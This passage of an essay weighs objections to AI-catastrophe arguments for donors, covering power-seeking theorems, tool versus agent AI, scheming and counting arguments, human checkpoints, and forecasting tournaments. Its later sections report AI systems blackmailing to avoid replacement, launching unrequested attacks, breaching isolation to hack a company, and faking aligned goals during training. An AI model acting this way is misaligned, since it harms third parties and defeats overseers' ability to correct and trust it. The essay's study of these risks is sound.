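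AI may therefore accelerate the parts of research where success is easy to check, and then stall. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He may be right, but his objection applies to only one kind of AI, and the donor's argument would still hold if a different kind proved dangerous.

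### From intelligence to power

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel questioned whether an AI far more intelligent than people would also be far more powerful. He asked readers to imagine 100 leading scientists and military strategists sent back in time with machine guns to defeat the Roman empire. Their knowledge stands for what an AI could work out by thinking, and their guns stand for its supercomputer. Kruel thought the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition, because they would know how to make more but would have no industry to make it with.

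He thought discovery had the same problem. Physicists need enormous particle accelerators to learn more about nature, and a machine that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait for the results. It also could not always tell which research would be useful, just as Benoît Mandelbrot could not have foreseen that filmmakers would use his work on fractals to create landscapes.

One commenter cited the 530 Spaniards who defeated the Aztecs despite being vastly outnumbered. Others objected that Rome had more soldiers, better technology and a more resilient society than the Aztecs. The debate then turned to what a few clever invaders can improvise. The Spaniards, for example, climbed a volcano to get sulfur for gunpowder and hired or enslaved local people. A mind running on a fast computer could also spend what felt to it like thousands of years on a plan. A skeptic answered that carrying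 out the plan would still take real time. Even a modern engineer who had enslaved a whole continent of Romans, the skeptic argued, could not make a single computer chip for perhaps a century, and the Romans could use that time to stop him.

The skeptic is right about the engineer in ancient Rome, but an AI built today would start in an economy that already makes chips, drugs and weapons, and it could reach much of that economy through the internet. It would need to gain control of existing industry, partly by getting people to work for it, and in this respect the Spanish conquest is a closer comparison. Kruel's objection is stronger against the idea that an AI could invent and build entirely new physical technology overnight.

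Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of AI. They divide "intelligence" into capability and power. A company, for example, can employ a brilliant analyst without letting the analyst spend its money. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that people and organizations will retain most of the control even when AI is highly capable, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

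Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone does not confer authority, but organizations may choose to give a machine that authority if it makes faster or better decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions their comparison with the Industrial Revolution, because people whose muscle was replaced by machines moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they renamed after their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI systems themselves. The "should be" is a recommendation, and people may not follow it even if it is good.

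They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't exactly acting against one's own interests, so the prediction may still be literally correct. But the finding is relevant to how powerful AI could become, because persuasion is one of the more obvious ways for a system without a body to get things done.

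### Time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue chiefly that AI will change the world slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish the invention of an AI method from innovation, which turns the method into useful products, and diffusion, in which people learn to use those products and organizations adapt to them. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate this with programming, where language models are the invention and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, while extreme personalization of software would come only with later adaptation. The later stages can take decades, and air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

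Evidence from the wider economy so far mostly supports the skeptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day, though the share rose when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

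However, slow adoption by ordinary firms is weak evidence about whether AI will far outstrip human power. An AI system that was trying to seize power would not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganize their work. The feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on them either, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat their arguments about the economy and about safety as largely separate. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

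A dangerous acceleration might also be hard to see from outside. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" version, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work that people pay for, so it would hardly appear in economic statistics. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be rapid while it is below 1. The speed of AI progress is therefore not enough to tell whether improvements are compounding, and many of the figures that would help, such as how companies divide their research spending between staff and computing, are not public.

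Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere near achieving self-improvement. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve it.

Kruel expected a warning for a different reason. He argued that an AI must understand its own workings to improve itself, so its makers could use the same understanding to detect a plan for world domination. An artificial agent, he wrote, is not a black box. This prediction has not held up well, because today's leading systems are neural networks with vast numbers of learned parameters that their makers can only partly interpret. An AI can also help to train a better successor without fully understanding either itself or the successor,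 as human researchers already do.

Without an intelligence explosion, an AI catastrophe is less likely but still possible. Thorstad acknowledges that Carlsmith's argument does not require an explosion, but he thinks arguments that do without one have more to prove. A slower rise gives rival AI projects time to compete and governments time to react. Less extraordinary machines may also be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. Advocates of the slower scenario therefore have to explain how hacking, money and influence could cause such a catastrophe when all those weapons probably would not.

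He adds that a more distant danger gives donors less reason to act now. Safety research on today's systems may be useless for later ones, and future donors will know more and probably have more money. This lowers f in the formula, while the other considerations lower P. A donor might put P at 10% and attribute nine-tenths of it to an intelligence explosion. If Thorstad persuades her to rule the explosion out, P falls to 1%. At the invented f of 1%, saving a life then costs $1,250, still much less than with malaria nets. If she also decides that money spent this early will do only a tenth as much good, the cost rises to $12,500, and the nets save lives for less.

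## Objections to the claim that AI systems will pursue harmful goals

An AI system powerful enough to defeat humanity would still have to use its power that way. Most advocates of AI safety expect it to pursue some goal that does not take people into account, and to harm them because they are in its way or because it has another use for what they need to live, rather than out of hatred.

Two claims support the expectation that AI systems will pursue harmful goals. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could aim to cure cancer or to make paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming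 more intelligent and keeping one's final goals unchanged. For example, a machine has to stay in operation whether its goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. It is an answer to people like the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that such a system would care about them. But it doesn't follow that harmful goals are likely, because developers train their systems to behave in ways that people want rather than picking goals at random.

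Instrumental convergence is closer to a prediction, but other reasons can outweigh a reason to seek power. Most people could use more money whatever their plans, but few rob banks to get it. A conflict of interest also doesn't have to end in extermination. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, pointed out that people are enormously more intelligent than mosquitoes, care nothing for their welfare and would like to be rid of them in at least some places, but haven't managed to eliminate them. He could easily imagine people preferring to trade with mosquitoes if that were possible. The comparison is not very reassuring, because mosquitoes survive by breeding much faster than humans can.

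### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Suppose, as a toy example, that a machine can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes, there is a 75% chance that it does best by staying on. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance is 99%.

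Even this small example has gaps. Nobody has shown that training makes every preference equally likely. The calculation also describes a machine that always makes the best choice for its goal, which a trained system may not do. And a machine can prefer to stay on without disempowering anyone. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues more broadly that an AI catastrophe of this kind requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one. The strong version goes beyond the claim that power is often useful and holds that AI systems would want so much of it that humanity would lose its own.

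The best reply is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), who formalizes the thesis using decision theory and finds at least some truth in it. But he thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. A million dollars gives more power than a seat on a city council for some purposes and less for others. This problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any purpose. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of the kind of AI that critics of an intelligence explosion doubt is possible. A reader who agrees with those critics should also expect less power-seeking.

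### Tools and agents

In 2012, Karnofsky objected to SI's assumption that a very intelligent machine would be an agent, acting in the world to achieve a goal. He thought it could instead be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into following the route.

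Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences to the user, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the steps, so they could leave out the instructions for execution. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could run as one. A very intelligent tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make SI's earlier theorizing unnecessary.

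Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that each step has serious difficulties that are easy to miss. A program can't examine every possible plan for curing a disease, so its recommendation will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. Displaying the result is hard too. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that it would. Its designers could require explanations that users understand, but then they would need some measure of a good explanation. A system scored on how happy its users end up, for example, might favor advice that leads them to take drugs.

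Karnofsky replied with a procedure for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan and print it, and people would question the program about the consequences and keep adjusting it until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI maximizes a function of its own sensory input, and nobody knew how to make it aim at something in the outside world. Its users also couldn't tell what its internal predictions were about. Yudkowsky was right that tools can give dangerous advice. Still, a person who must approve each plan can refuse a strange one, which nobody can do when the machine acts by itself.

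The bigger problem for Karnofsky's argument was that people might not want tools. Yudkowsky noted that most software already acts without a person's approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for anyone to approve them. Karnofsky had considered that developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that developers so reckless would also ignore SI's safety theories, so they would have to be stopped by security measures. That is a reasonable objection to funding SI, but in making it he conceded that the agents might be built.

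Companies did go on to sell agents. At first, chatbots worked much like Karnofsky's tools, answering questions and leaving the user to act. Developers then let the same models run programs, browse the web and send messages. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Karnofsky was right that the same system can often run in either mode, but this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent.

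People may still keep the most important decisions for themselves. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares an agent with a person using an equally capable tool. The agent is quicker because it doesn't have to stop and consult anything, just as someone good at mental arithmetic is quicker than someone who has to find a calculator. This speed helps in a supermarket but hardly matters when buying a house. So humans with tools might remain competitive at large, slow tasks such as scientific research, and they would be easier to trust.

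### Weak goals and nearly right goals

Katja Grace, who wrote this critique for the research group AI Impacts, also doubts that agents must be dangerous. She thinks the word "goal-directed" covers very different things. At one extreme is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on a single measure of how good outcomes are and has a use for almost any resource. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes could satisfy both, but the two people may still fight over the energy needed to make them.

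No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations would be impossibly long, so all real systems fall somewhere short of that, with a thermostat at the opposite extreme. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then do Y". It could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to get houses tidied or tending to turn itself into a maximizer. Buyers might prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to workers who advance the company's success by unforeseen means.

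That is plausible for housework, but people will also want AI to do things nobody can do now, such as curing an incurable disease. To succeed, a system must find a method people haven't thought of, and some possible methods involve acquiring resources or deceiving someone. Competition also makes tasks harder. If one political party uses AI to win an election, the other party's AI has to beat it. This reply gives a good reason to expect AI systems to be inventive, but an inventive system could also find harmless methods.

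Grace next questions whether an AI's goals have to match human values exactly. Yudkowsky argued that value is "fragile", because leaving out one component can ruin the result. A machine with all our values except a dislike of boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave it out. A programmer writing down human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a system that learns from examples makes smaller errors. People's values also differ, so an AI whose values were only slightly off might rule no worse than a human stranger would.

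She makes an important exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the goals its makers want. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything, however good its behavior looks. A goal can also be nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. This is less of a problem for an image generator, which usually has to produce an ordinary face, than for a powerful agent, which might change the world until few situations resembled its training.

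Grace's last point about goals is that they may be short-term. A chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game has no reason to spend the game earning money to invest in better chess. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to build machines that do. Short-term goals would make a slow scheme to take over the world less likely, but they are less reassuring if a machine can do great damage within the time its task allows.

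### Counting goals

Another dispute concerns schemers, systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith considered in the report *Scheming AIs*. One argument for expecting them is that surviving training would help a system achieve almost any long-term goal, so a great many goals would give it reason to behave well in training. A system that is honestly well-behaved must have one of a much narrower range of goals. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

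Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. A function that answers those 992 correctly can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so nearly all such functions are useless outside the training examples. The network learned to add numbers that were not in the training examples, even though the counting argument implies that it should have learned one of the useless functions.

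Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. A die can come to rest in countless orientations, but it almost never balances on a corner. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses an older puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to make a similar point. The puzzle concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" chord, like a "random" goal, has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is chosen.

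Defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it may still favor schemers, because "behave well now and pursue some goal later" works with any goal, including very simple ones. One commenter added that a system able to deceive its makers would give the right answers in training whatever it wanted, so we can learn little about its goals from good performance there.

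This preserves the form of the argument, but it makes the conclusion depend on facts about training that nobody knows well. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased against scheming because it would require long chains of reasoning and sudden changes of behavior in response to subtle cues. An exchange beneath the 2026 post illustrates how much selection can matter. Perhaps very few of the possible genomes that yield an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody yet knows how easily training produces AI systems that don't want to kill people.

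Experiments on simpler systems have had mixed results. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program performed well in training, but it had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin, which is misalignment on a small scale. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go after it. The fix was easy because they knew what had gone wrong. The makers of a system may not know this if they can't list all the situations it will meet.

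Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is one of the few skeptical estimates below 0.25%, the break-even P for the gift in the worked example. But to reject the gift on this basis, a donor must also dismiss the other ways AI could kill everyone and be very sure that Belrose and Pope are right. Suppose she is 95% sure of their figure and would put the risk at 10% if they are wrong. If scheming is the only danger and always ends in extinction, her P is about 0.6%, and the gift saves a life for about $2,100.

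A later essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory for their claim that AIs trained by present methods will have alien preferences. This objection is partly right, because if a scheming AI would also behave well, good behavior can't be evidence against scheming. But misbehavior can be evidence for at least part of the advocates' case, and AIs have misbehaved a good deal since 2025.

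### What AI agents have done

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated jobs at fictional companies. In one test, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The test therefore showed that a model could act to preserve itself without being asked to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

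More capable models have not reliably behaved better. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking ability broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests that had been set up incorrectly.

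METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This looks like a modest form of instrumental convergence, since access to another company's systems was useful for a goal unrelated to that company, and the agents took it. It also resembles Karnofsky's 2016 example of a machine that tampers with its reward. Grace's picture of a world in which AI systems rarely do anything shocking has held up poorly. So has the hope that short-term goals would keep agents within bounds, because a test is a short-term task.

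A skeptic can fairly read the same finding the other way. The agents had been told to hack and went too far, which is very different from secretly plotting against humanity. METR's account of their motive gives no sign that they wanted lasting power or meant anyone harm. The Anthropic breaches partly reflect human mistakes in setting up the tests. These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents will take serious unauthorized actions, but much weaker evidence that such actions will grow into a catastrophe.

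Some invented figures illustrate how much weaker this evidence is. Suppose a donor put P, the probability that AI will destroy humanity, at 2% before July. She thinks an incident like this one was 90% likely if AI is going to destroy humanity and 60% likely if it isn't. Her P should rise to about 3%. It should rise far more if she had thought such incidents nearly impossible unless AI was going to destroy humanity, as someone who expected AI to behave like a tool might have.

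### Chances to intervene

Even a machine with harmful goals might not get to act on them if people stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker has advised anyone worried about an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" simply not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such remarks:

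1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it runs on, to automate the whole economy, to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and to leave it switched on.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People are therefore able to prevent the catastrophe.

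Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after the machine exists are of little use, because a superintelligence could earn money by trading, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This follows fairly easily from how they define superintelligence, as a system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. The later checkpoints would be more useful against a less capable machine.

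They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people can recognize a dangerous system before they finish it and can all agree to stop. New abilities sometimes appear in AI models without warning. No leading laboratory joined in when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks, called for a six-month pause in 2023.

The argument is also weak because it concludes that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, whereas P depends on whether they will. Several checkpoints may not help much, because a company that misses the danger at the first may miss it at the others for the same reason.

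Both sides can cite events from 2026. People did notice the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on July 13 and which the company disclosed three days later. But OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It then paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report.

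OpenAI found a fault before release and withheld, at least for a time, a product it could have sold. That is a better outcome than the failure of the 2023 pause gave Swoboda and colleagues reason to expect. But tests revealed this fault, and they would not reveal one in a system that behaved well until it was free. By the time OpenAI acted, its agents had already broken into another company. Its rivals are also under no obligation to do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

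## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can be trusted

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the worked example, a gift saves a life for $125 if P is 10%. Some critics reject any such price because they think nobody can estimate P.

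*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence and give the number alone no weight. They think people forget this about AI because most probabilities people encounter come from a sound method, which makes any number look more solid than words. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by citing past frequencies, using a model that both accept, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

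### Frequencies, models and judgment

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the accidents of similar drivers. Such a group of comparable cases is called a *reference class*. The insurer could use drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro had no exact precedent in 2015, but could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

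People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction by AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks become rarer in a very regular pattern. Extending the trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover about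 three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and the extrapolation adds another seven. A slight downward bend in the trend line would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. The same exercise for AI would start from far fewer deaths, and those would involve today's systems rather than the future ones that worry people.

A good model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimates because asteroids are a purely physical system. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain,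 but this helps at most to predict when such a machine will arrive, not whether people will keep control of it. Carlsmith's estimate is divided into six steps, like a model, but he assigns the probability of each step by judgment.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe rest on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". titotal argues that they vary so much partly because the probability of extinction has no obvious lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania, by contrast, knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

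An estimate meant to be modest can also be far too high. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Someone who knows little about AI and says 5% for the same reason may be making the same mistake. Others may then repeat the 5% because a respected person said it, until it seems moderate.

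### Calibration and track records

Forecasters can earn trust by being right often. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, those she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. A weather forecaster makes enough predictions in a year for anyone to check this. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%, they give survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, so even surviving to 2100 would be almost no evidence for one forecast over the other.

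Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people who have been right about other things can therefore be trusted to forecast AI catastrophe. If an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens were about to land, her record on elections would be no reason to believe her.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can have a good record despite tending to exaggerate rare dangers. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for giving 1% to an event that never happens is only 0.0001, and the penalty for giving it one in a million is practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities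 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart by their Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million.

Their conclusion that nobody could ever detect such a bias goes too far. In their example, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters agree about all the others. A test made up entirely of rare events would reveal the bias much faster. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, either she is overestimating or something with a 5% chance has occurred. But this would only show whether she exaggerates the risks on the test, and nobody has 300 risks that resemble extinction by AI.

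Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules may reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best to lean towards the top of it. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, her best report is the mean, about 0.5%, or 50 times the lower figure. A donor who maximizes expected value needs the mean, as the coin example showed, so for that donor this isn't a distortion.

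Selection bias is a more serious worry, because people who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community, and that fear of extinction draws some people to forecasting. titotal mentions biases in the other direction, such as assuming that the future will be like the present or avoiding frightening information, but nobody can measure how far these biases cancel out.

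### What the forecasting tournament found

The most careful attempt to collect such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various risks and superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining their reasons, with prizes for the best explanations. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more the closer they came.

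The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. If f is 1%, which is an invented value, a gift to AI safety would cost about $3,300 per expected life saved using the superforecasters' median and about $420 using the experts'.

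Both costs are below GiveWell's rounded figure of $5,000, but the cost based on the superforecasters' estimate is only slightly below that of GiveWell's cheapest program, vitamin A supplements. Some of the other results are above the GiveWell benchmark.

| Forecasters | Median P by 2100 | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | $3,300 |
| All AI experts (29) | 3% | $420 |
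| Superforecasters best at predicting others' forecasts (16) | 0.088% | $14,200 |
| AI experts best at predicting others' forecasts (5) | 0.24% | $5,200 |
| Superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070 (78) | 1% | $1,250 |
| AI experts, assuming AGI by 2070 (23) | 6% | $210 |

Participants who predicted other people's forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk themselves. If this skill also makes people better at judging the distant future, the nets look like a better use of money. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with this skill are also more accurate on short-range questions, but adds that it may only reflect familiarity. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Five experts and 16 superforecasters are also very few people to base a decision on.

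Even within each group, estimates varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of trying to persuade each other.

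Averaging the superforecasters' answers instead of taking the median gives at least the break-even probability of 0.25%, even if everyone outside the top quarter said zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the most worried quarter, whose judgment nobody can check.

Counting only extinction also leaves out deaths from smaller catastrophes. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 2.13%. Subtracting the 0.38% for extinction leaves very roughly a 1.75% chance of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people but not everyone. If a gift reduced this risk by 1% as well, the cost per life saved would fall from $3,300 to about $2,250. Some participants thought an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone because millions of people live in remote places, and it would gain little from hunting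 them down.

Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among extinction risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates were low. This is good evidence that they considered AI neglected compared with nuclear war or engineered diseases, but the question didn't include causes outside extinction risk, such as malaria nets.

The lack of agreement is a reason for caution. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs. Strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not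 about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The institute later had skeptics and worried forecasters argue about AI in more depth, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that AI systems actually made on four tests.

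| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two groups had almost identical accuracy over all 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, so the results give little reason to trust the experts more about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, underestimating the price of green hydrogen and greatly overestimating the amount of carbon capture. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the program.

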